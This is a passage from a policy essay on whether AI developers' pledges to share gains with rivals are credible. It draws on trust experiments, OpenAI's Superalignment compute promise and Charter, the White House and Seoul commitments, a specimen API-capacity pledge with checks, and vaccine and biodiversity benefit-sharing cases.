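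A developer's own shareholders may not punish it for breaking a pledge to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Voters who dislike a rival may be glad when their leader abandons a concession to it, and shareholders may be equally glad to keep $30 billion that the company had promised to a competitor. Allies can sometimes punish the breach instead, but Yoder notes that they have to disapprove of it and have other partners available. For a developer, the closest equivalents to allies are customers, staff and research partners who could move to another company.

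Laboratory experiments on ordinary promises are more encouraging. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired students in a game of trust. The first player could take a safe $5 for each of them or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of winning $12. Because that gamble could fail, a first player who received nothing could not be sure that the second had cheated.

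In some of the 87 pairs of students, the second player could send a written message first, and many used it to promise to be fair. When messages were allowed, the share of first players who trusted their partner rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and the share of second players who chose the fair option rose from 44 to 67 per cent. Nothing enforced the promises, so the students who made them seem to have disliked breaking their word or disappointing someone who relied on it.

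In a 2010 review of experiments, the psychologist Daniel Balliet found that communication increased cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, with face-to-face discussion increasing it by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by 0.46. This favours research collaborations, in which the two sides' staff meet regularly, over a promise that a company only publishes on its website. But participants in these experiments usually have little money at stake, and they decide for themselves whether to keep their promises. When a company's promise comes due, the people who made it may have left, and their successors may feel no guilt about breaking it.

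### The gap between a company and its government

A sincere company may still be unable to keep its pledge, because its government can forbid an export or take control of the company. Suppose a foreign state is 75 per cent sure that an American developer intends to share its gains, but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the US government would allow it. The state should then put its chance of receiving a share at about 38 per cent. Even if it were certain that the company was sincere, that chance would rise only to 50 per cent.

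Patell and Guest write about the US government because it would control the army, but they give several reasons why the distinction between the government and AI companies matters less than it seems. The government can buy AI systems from companies that remain independent, it may become more closely involved with them, and foreign governments may assume a close connection even where none exists. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes contracts that give foreign governments some grounds for this assumption. Under these contracts, frontier AI companies can help the Pentagon understand the risks of upcoming models and avoid strategic surprise.

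A company's close ties to its home government make its conduct more relevant to a foreign state, but not necessarily more reassuring. The foreign state may see a generous company as an arm of that government and wonder what the generosity is meant to hide.

A developer and its government can also be openly at odds. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that on 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The wider debate is about which military uses of AI the law should allow and who should decide. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that such disputes make nationalisation plausible, because a state is less likely to accept a developer's limits once it cannot do without the model.

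When an AI company goes to court against its own government's defence department, a foreign state could draw two opposite conclusions. The company is taking a real risk, which suggests that it means what it says about its limits. But the dispute also shows that the government wants something different and is prepared to pressure the company to get it. The foreign state might come to trust the company more but trust the government, which commands the army, less.

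A foreign state therefore learns little about the government from a company's promise unless the government also acts. The government could issue an export licence covering the whole period of the pledge, or endorse the pledge in its own talks with the foreign state. CSET's researchers likewise suggest that compatible messages from government and company leaders make commitments about AI more credible. A licence is better evidence than an endorsement, because to issue one the government has to overrule officials who would rather keep the chips at home. It could still revoke the licence, so early deliveries remain worth more than later ones.

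This problem is smaller for pledges between companies in the same country. Their government might still block a payment or take over the winner, but neither company has to worry that the other's promise hides a foreign state's military plans. A Chinese company's promise to an American one would raise the same doubts as an American company's promise would in Beijing.

### How a pledge can alarm a rival

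A developer that suddenly offers to share enormous gains may make its rival wonder whether it is about to achieve them. Patell and Guest discuss this danger in military policy. If the Pentagon tightened its rules for secret weapons programmes that use AI, other countries might find the extra oversight reassuring, or they might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a rule change is only weak evidence of a decisive breakthrough.

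A pledge, however, could make the rival more afraid even as it strengthened the rival's belief in the project's good intentions. In the earlier example, the pledge and one delivery lowered the rival's estimate of the risk of domination from 21 to 17 per cent. If the same pledge also raised the rival's estimate of the project's chance of finishing first from 60 to 80 per cent, the overall risk would be 23 per cent, which is higher than the original 21.

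A rival could also take a pledge as a sign that the developer is not far ahead, since in Bova and colleagues' model a firm with a large enough lead gains nothing from a windfall clause. The rival's conclusion will depend mostly on timing and on what else it knows. A pledge that follows a record test score or a sudden increase in secrecy is more likely to frighten the rival.

A developer can reduce the risk that a rival will take its pledge as a sign of a breakthrough by making the pledge long before it expects the gains and renewing it on a fixed date each year. It could also link payments to a public measure, such as profits as a share of world output, so that it does not have to predict when a breakthrough will come. If the pledge has to follow a breakthrough, the developer should tell the rival about the pledge privately before announcing it, and be ready to answer questions about what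 the new system can do.

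## Writing the terms and checking delivery: the record of AI companies

A rival can learn from a developer's deliveries only if the two agree on what counts as a delivery. In the earlier example, four deliveries out of four raised the rival's estimate of the developer's sincerity from 33 to 75 per cent. If the developer had promised "substantial compute" and sent 200 chips, it could have called that a delivery while the rival called it a failure, and the rival would have learned very little.

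A developer leaves less room for such arguments if it states these terms:

| Term | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Amount | How many chips, tokens or dollars it will provide |
| Denominator | If the amount is a percentage, the total it refers to and the date of that total |
| Dates | When delivery starts and ends, and how much falls due in between |
| Model tier | Which model the recipient can use, and what happens when a better one comes out |
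| Recipient | Who gets the benefit, and whether the developer can substitute someone else |
| Suspension | Which events allow the developer to stop delivering, and for how long |
| Reporting | Who measures delivery and who publishes the result |
| Failure | What the developer will do after a missed delivery |

Outsiders also need these terms to tell whether a developer has broken a promise. A developer breaks a promise if it fails to do what the promise plainly required. It openly revises a promise if it announces new terms, and its reasons for them, before the old ones fall due. Other promises are so vague that the developer and its critics can cite the same conduct to argue that the promise was kept or broken. The difference between breaking and openly revising a promise matters to a rival that has slowed down in return, because an open revision gives it time to speed up again.

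The evidence on how AI companies have kept their voluntary pledges comes from the companies' announcements, journalists' interviews with insiders, and studies that score public documents. Hardly any of these pledges were made to competitors, so the record shows only how companies treat voluntary promises in general. They might be less likely to keep a promise to help a rival.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

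On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. At the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this effort 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date". Further down, it said it would provide the compute "over the next four years" to solve superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

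By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI allocated chips through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

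Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike said publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. They said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

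In a letter about OpenAI's safety practices that summer, five US senators asked Altman whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that it would continue to do so over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also claimed in his reply that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team. The next day Altman posted that the 20 per cent was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

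The original announcement gives OpenAI some support, since the company did say that many teams would contribute. But in 2023 it promised the compute specifically for aligning superintelligence, and in 2024 it described the purpose as AI safety in general. The broader description could include work that OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as testing a chatbot before launch.

Altman's post, like the senators' question, also left out the words "secured to date", which greatly affect the size of the commitment. A fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 is about 20,600 H100 chips, while a fifth of its estimate for the end of 2025 is 340,000.

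According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. A former employee named Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband its AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams (Mendocino Voice, 2026). That date conflicts with Kahn's report from May 2024, which is probably more reliable on this point because he wrote it within days of the event.

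### Three readings of 20 per cent

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in July 2023, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year. A chip-year is one chip used for one year.

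| Reading | Chips in each of years 1 to 3 | Chips in year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 per cent for three years, then the rest | 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

If the team had 2 per cent of that total in its first year, the top of the range the New Yorker reported, it received a tenth of what was due on the first reading and two-fifths on the second. On the last reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it disbanded the team.

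"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If the company had 100,000 chips running and contracts for another 100,000, every figure in the table would double.

The same percentage came up again in August 2026, in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). With the new monitoring, work that used to need 100 chips needs about 120, so monitoring takes about a sixth of the new total. OpenAI could perhaps count that compute towards "safety efforts across the entire company", but it could hardly count it as research on aligning superintelligence unless the monitoring also served as an experiment.

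If OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, the evidence suggests it broke that promise. If it promised the same amount to safety work anywhere in the company, it has until July 2027 to deliver. Outsiders cannot judge the second version without knowing how much compute all of OpenAI's safety teams have used, and Kwon's letter did not give a figure. Naming the recipient and setting a yearly schedule would have prevented most of the dispute.

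The team also had to request its chips every quarter from the managers who wanted them for other projects. A developer that intends to keep such a pledge should set the compute aside before it divides up the rest. Setting it aside first matters even more for an outside recipient, which has no one present when managers decide the budget.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles and not the company's governing legal document, directly addresses racing. In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

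Most of the pledges discussed so far compensate whoever comes second, but under this one the second-placed developer would withdraw. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader with only one rival could choose full safety if it was certain that the rival would withdraw.

But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, or who would estimate its chance of success. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that OpenAI would approve of its values, a 50% chance that OpenAI would then agree the rival was close enough to AGI, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then keep its word. The rival should put its chance of getting help at one in eight.

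The clause also works badly in a close race. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI could always believe it was about as likely as anyone else to finish first. If OpenAI ever agreed with a rival to stop competing, as the clause promises, the agreement could also raise the competition law problems described earlier.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI still had the clause on its website in June 2026, but Altman had published a newer set of principles, *Our principles* (2026), in April, and OpenAI (2026) named five principles as the guide for its work in its June policy agenda. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the April document does not mention stepping aside for another project, although OpenAI promises in it to be transparent about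 when, how and why its principles change. Insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation.

A rival therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI has withdrawn the clause or merely stopped mentioning it. Even if the clause is still in force, it is too vague for anyone to show that OpenAI has broken it. A developer can make a pledge's status clear by stating that it remains in force until a fixed date or until the developer publishes a withdrawal notice.

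### Promises of money

OpenAI openly revised its promise to cap investors' returns. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion, could receive at most 100 times that investment. In late 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI changed to a structure without caps. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to a new structure, which gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares.

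The change helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and hurts it if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. Suppose the caps would have allowed investors to receive $1 trillion in total, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now has a 26 per cent stake instead.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent of the stock |
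|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

A windfall clause is meant for the extraordinary gains in the last row of the table, so the promise to share such gains became much weaker, even though the nonprofit received a very valuable stake. The revision was open in that public officials examined it. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement but drew less attention to that change. The scholar of nonprofits who wrote the Business Standard article noticed it in a tax form.

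Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). A rival that never gave OpenAI money could expect to find it even harder to win in court, though the verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept every promise it made.

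The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the next year, and at that rate spending $25 billion would take 25 years.

Even the promise with a date needs careful wording. WTOP News reported that the OpenAI Foundation would "grant out" the $1 billion over the next year, while Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that it would "invest" at least that much "this year". Unlike a grant, an investment can earn the money back. The deadline is the end of December 2026 by Observer's account and late March 2027 by WTOP's.

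The foundation has a fairly good record on a smaller pledge. It announced $50 million for community organisations and granted $40.5 million of that, or 81 per cent, to 208 nonprofits in 2025. But the new promise is about 130 times the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024, so it is hard to judge from past performance.

### What companies did after promising the White House

The most complete study of AI companies' voluntary promises covers eight commitments they made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to let people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later.

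In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every question, and the whole group settled disagreements.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing practices. If so, their higher scores aren't evidence that signing changed anything.

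Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but their scores for individual companies support the lower figure. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

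These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that it never described would score zero. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. The study also gave credit for good steps even when a company did something else that undermined them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

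OpenAI's result shows how much this method can miss. The company got the point for advancing safety research. Wang and colleagues did not use news reports, so they could not count Kahn's report that OpenAI had deprived its own safety team of compute. OpenAI did fail the question about empowering trust and safety teams, as did every company except Google and Inflection. That question required evidence that the company gave such a team enough resources or authority.

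The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, almost a quarter. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as the promise to work on "protecting children". Many of these commitments are therefore too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them.

The commitments signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company that always stayed slightly behind its competitors would never have produced a covered model. Those signed from September covered models more powerful than the company's own best, so each company's next flagship would count. A pledge of access to a "frontier model" can have the same problem as the July terms, because a developer that falls behind could claim that it no longer has one.

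Nobody monitored the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, with an entry for each part and a note of what they would have done anyway. OpenAI (2025) published its own account of progress on voluntary commitments in February 2025, describing work with the outside testers METR and Apollo Research, rewards for finding security flaws, and new research on testing methods. Outsiders can learn from such an account what a company did, but they also need a target fixed in advance to know whether it did enough.

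### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable and how they would avoid them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of the published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Most companies did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or say which capabilities would lead them to pause.

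A company could keep its promise and still score badly, because the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues also judged only the companies' documents, not whether the companies followed them. Their results are more useful for showing how little an outsider could check, since outsiders can't show that a company failed to pause if it never said when it would.

### Promises changed and made in 2026

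Anthropic had been more specific than most, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

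This was an open revision, and Gan's results partly support the reason for it. Slowing down alone reduced the risk, but much less than a common rule did.

The new condition works like a ground for suspension that Anthropic judges for itself. If a significant lead means more than a few months, Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies suggests that the condition will rarely hold. Anthropic did delay training its next model later in the year, so a company can slow down without having promised to. But a rival offered a share of the gains might worry that, when payment fell due, the developer would reason similarly and decide that competition had made the promise unaffordable.

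At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, developers promised, among other things, to strengthen testing of their models in more languages and cultural settings. They did not specify how much testing they would add, so a company could claim to have kept the promise after adding one test in Hindi.

The promises of September 2026 have more substance. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. About two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. They are to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI also set out protocols for on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publishing results.

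This is early evidence of follow-through, and it covers several terms that earlier pledges lacked. How much the evaluators can tell outsiders will depend on how long OpenAI may delay publication and who settles disputes. Because their work concerns the safety of OpenAI's models, they will not find out whether the company has delivered compute to anyone unless it widens their task.

In the White House Accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor is an improvement on the commitments of 2023, which nobody monitored. But if each company writes its own controls, an auditor can confirm only that the company followed them, not that they were strict enough. The Accord has no legal force. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules, including common requirements for testing and independent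 assessment, which would give auditors a shared standard.

### A specimen pledge for reserved API capacity

A developer could use the following wording as a starting point. The figures are illustrative, and the developer would insert the names.

> (1) From 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2029, the Developer will reserve capacity for the Recipient to generate 2 million output tokens a minute in the first year and 4 million in the second. The Recipient may send three input tokens for each output token. The Developer will not charge for input or output tokens. (2) The Recipient may use every model the Developer sells to any other customer through its API, from the day that customer can use it. The Developer will state which model answered each request. (3) The service will work for at least 99.5 per cent of the minutes in each month. For at least 95 per cent of requests with fewer than 10,000 input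 tokens, the answer will begin within five seconds and continue at 40 tokens a second or faster. (4) The Developer will take the capacity from chips it would otherwise use to train or test new models. (5) The Developer may suspend access only if a government order forbids it, if it withdraws the same model from all customers for safety reasons, or if the Recipient uses the answers to train a model or cause harm. A shortage of chips is not a reason to suspend. The Developer will explain any suspension in writing within 24 hours and end it when the reason no longer applies. (6) An auditor approved by both sides will publish a report on clauses 1 to 5 within 30 days of the end of each quarter. (7) If the Developer misses a target, it will publish the reason within 10 days and provide the missing tokens within 90 days, at times the Recipient chooses. If it cannot, it will pay another supplier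 to provide them. (8) The Developer will publish any change to this pledge 180 days before it takes effect. This pledge creates no legal obligation.

At 2 million tokens a minute, the recipient could generate about 1.05 trillion tokens in the first year. That is slightly more than the trillion-token pledge discussed earlier, which was worth $20 million at the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate protects the recipient better than a yearly total, because a developer that promised only a total could supply most of the tokens at night or in December.

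The allowance doubles in the second year, but a recipient that wanted to keep pace with a developer growing as fast as OpenAI would ask for a steeper increase.

Clause 2 avoids the words "best model" because a recipient can find out which models the developer sells but not which ones it keeps for itself. A developer that offers some dangerous capabilities only to vetted customers would need an exception, and should write it into the pledge before releasing a model with those capabilities.

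### What the recipient can check

| Promise | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Once a month, at an unannounced time, send enough requests to use the full rate for ten minutes | The service rejects requests or produces fewer than 20 million tokens |
| Uptime | Send a short request every minute from two separate networks | Both requests fail in more than 216 minutes of a 30-day month |
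| Speed | Time the start of each answer and the rate at which the rest arrives | More than 5 per cent of answers start late or arrive too slowly |
| Model version | Put the same private questions to the reserved service and to an ordinary paid account | The scores differ by more than chance would explain |
| Suspension | Compare each interruption with the service that other customers receive | The recipient loses access while others keep it, and no permitted reason applies |

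In the first year, the capacity test uses only 20 million of the roughly 86 billion output tokens available in a month, and those 20 million are worth $400 at list price. Using two networks for the uptime test prevents the recipient from blaming the developer for a fault in the recipient's own internet connection.

The model test needs many questions. If a model answers 80 per cent of 400 questions correctly, two runs can easily differ by five percentage points by chance. A three-point gap would therefore mean little, but a ten-point gap would be a good reason to complain. With 2,500 questions, a gap of more than about two points would be suspicious.

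The recipient should mix these questions in with its ordinary work, so that the developer can't recognise them and send them to a better model. It should also repeat the test every month, because a comparison with paying customers won't show whether the developer has made the model worse for everyone.

Making up for a failure costs the developer very little. If the service were down for 500 minutes in one month of the first year, the recipient would lose a billion output tokens, worth $20,000 at list price. The recipient can learn more about the developer from when the failures happen than from what they cost, especially if they happen only when chips are scarce.

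The recipient alone cannot check clause 4, because the tokens look the same whether the chips came from training, from safety research or from an idle data centre. The auditor would have to see how the developer divided its compute before and after the pledge began. A developer could ask an evaluator already embedded in the company to do this, but the developer would have to give the evaluator access to its compute records as well as its models.

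## What benefit-sharing promises in other fields show

AI companies have made hardly any promises to their rivals, so most of the evidence on how promises to share turn out comes from other fields. Governments and companies have promised to share vaccines, nuclear technology and the profits from genetic data. For each promise, it helps to ask what was offered, how binding it was, how much arrived, and whether the recipient then behaved differently. The nuclear cases are closest to a pledge to slow an AI race, because the countries that shared the technology wanted the recipients not to build nuclear weapons. The health and biodiversity cases give better evidence of how much arrived, because people counted the doses and the money.

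### Vaccines in exchange for viruses

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and the Indonesian government objected that Indonesians would be unable to afford it. WHO's member states settled the dispute in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under the framework, countries supply virus samples to WHO's laboratory network, and manufacturers that want the samples sign contracts to provide something in return.

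Under WHO's standard contract, *SMTA 2*, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine it makes, or reserve a similar share for WHO to buy at an affordable price. According to WHO's *Influenza*, the company supplies that share as it produces the vaccine, so that poorer countries get some at the same time as everyone else.

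By December 2025 WHO had more than 100 of these contracts and had secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. If manufacturers made a billion doses in the first six months of a pandemic, WHO could claim about 110 million of them without waiting for rich countries to finish vaccinating their own people.

Nobody knows whether manufacturers would honor these contracts, because no influenza pandemic has begun since they were signed. The 2009 pandemic, which came before them, suggests what could go wrong. Fidler's *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010) describes how the Australian government told a manufacturer to meet Australia's needs before exporting vaccine to the United States. The United States had promised to donate a tenth of its own supply, but postponed the donation until Americans at high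 risk had their doses. A contract with WHO binds the manufacturer, but its government could still stop the shipment.

Companies that use WHO's laboratory network also pay yearly contributions, which should total about $28 million a year. Payments began in 2012, so at that rate they would have reached $392 million by the end of 2025. WHO reports $350 million in payments, or 89 per cent of that amount, which is a good record given that it has little power to enforce them.

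It is harder to tell whether the promise changed what countries do. Most had shared influenza samples with WHO for decades before any company offered them vaccine in return. Indonesia did get a better deal by withholding samples the manufacturers needed, but an AI developer that falls behind seldom supplies the leader with anything comparable. A share of one model's tokens also loses much of its value when the next model comes out, whereas a share of vaccine production stays useful for as long as the pandemic lasts.

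### Doses promised in a shortage

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many poorer countries relied on COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme that WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and others launched in April 2020. COVAX bought some doses under contract and received others as donations from richer governments, so we can compare binding and non-binding promises made in the same emergency.

The contracts gave little protection at first. In September 2021 COVAX held legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion doses but had delivered only 240 million, including donations, according to Gavi. That is about 5 per cent, although many of the doses were not yet due. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and that spring the Indian government had halted most vaccine exports to deal with a surge of infections at home.

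Donors were also slow. By late October 2021, wealthy countries had delivered about 150 million of the 1.3 billion doses they had promised, according to Health Policy Watch's *Less Than 10% of Vaccine Dose Donations Promised to COVAX*. (The article puts the share at 9 per cent, but its figures give 11.5.) Britain had pledged 100 million doses at the G7 summit that June. Bond, a network of British aid organisations, pointed out that 70 million would probably not arrive until 2022 (Bond 2021).

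Vaccine donors' record looks better when compared with the delivery schedule than with total pledges. In mid-2021, when pledges stood at 515 million doses, Gavi expected about 215 million donated doses to be available by the end of October and about 260 million by the end of November. In late October donors were about 30 per cent behind that schedule. Devex reported that COVAX had delivered 307 million donated doses by 29 November, which was ahead of schedule but less than a quarter of the 1.3 billion pledged. Donors had more than doubled their pledges since the summer, and many of the new doses were not due until well into 2022. A rival assessing a large AI pledge should likewise ask how much of it is due this year.

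The timing also caused problems for recipients. If the two counts are comparable, COVAX delivered about as many donated doses in those five weeks as in all the months before. Gavi had warned in the summer that bunching deliveries late in the year could overwhelm health services. COVAX later asked donors for more predictable deliveries and vaccines with a longer shelf life. In January 2022, a UNICEF official told the European Parliament that poorer countries had refused more than 100 million doses in a single month, mainly because the doses were about to expire.

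Donors could have shared more doses than the shortage suggests. In *The world needs deliveries, not pledges*, Taylor and Biru counted 6.9 billion doses bought by high-income countries, more than five per person, and 238 million bought by low-income countries. The richer governments kept large reserves because they did not know which vaccines would work best or how many boosters people would need. A developer that expects chips to be scarce next year could easily hold back compute in the same way.

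On 17 May 2021, President Biden said that the United States would send 80 million Covid-19 vaccine doses abroad within six weeks (Health Policy Watch, 2021). The country missed that deadline, but five weeks after it, on 3 August, the White House announced that more than 110 million doses had been shipped. Because the pledge included a date, anyone could see that the doses were late.

COVAX eventually delivered nearly 1.9 billion doses to 146 economies, according to Gavi (2023). Less than a third had arrived by the end of November 2021. At that point, 94 per cent of people in low-income countries had not had a first dose, according to Think Global Health.

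Countries that received donated vaccines owed the donors nothing in return, so donors could not use the donations to reward good conduct. But governments did react to depending on foreign vaccines. In April 2021, soon after India restricted vaccine exports, the African Union set a goal of making 60 per cent of Africa's vaccines on the continent by 2040. If a state that relied on an American developer's API reacted the same way to an interruption in service, it would build its own frontier models and join the race.

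Vaccine donors had more reason to keep their promises than an AI developer would have to help a rival, and less to lose. They were not competing with the countries they supplied, and uncontrolled infection abroad could produce new variants that threatened them too. However, API capacity needs no refrigeration or flights, so a developer would have fewer excuses than a vaccine donor for delivering late.

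### A treaty without its terms

After COVID-19, WHO's member states tried to agree on the terms of sharing before the next emergency. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. It calls for participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic, with at least half of that share free. In return, countries are to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly.

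The member states left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. Negotiators did not finish it by the May 2026 Assembly, when WHO (2026) said they needed more time. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a September round ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, but reports that delegates from both sides found the talks calm. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, still gives May 2027 as the target.

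One dispute is over whether companies must sign enforceable contracts before using the material. Developed countries also want to allow anonymous downloads of the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. WHO would then have trouble finding out which companies owed it vaccine.

Eighteen months after the Assembly adopted the agreement, which is meant to be binding, it still binds nobody. A similar delay would be too long for AI developers, because the last stretch of the race takes only 18 months in Gan's main case. A developer that announced the principle of sharing and left the terms for later might finish the race before negotiating them.

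### A voluntary share of profits

The Cali Fund is the closest existing arrangement to a promise to share commercial gains. Countries created it at a United Nations biodiversity summit in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, and it opened in February 2025. Companies that make drugs, cosmetics or seeds often use free genetic data on plants, animals and microbes from public databases. The fund invites these companies to pay for using the data, and half the money is to go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

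Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* quotes the terms, under which a company should pay if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit would pay $1 million on either basis, though no law requires it to pay.

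In 2025 the fund received $1,000, all from the British firm TierraViva AI, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. Makowska-Curran's *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* uses data on 21,690 eligible firms to estimate that the fund could raise about $3.6 billion a year if all of them paid, or $929 million under more realistic assumptions about participation. In nearly two years, it has collected about $10,000.

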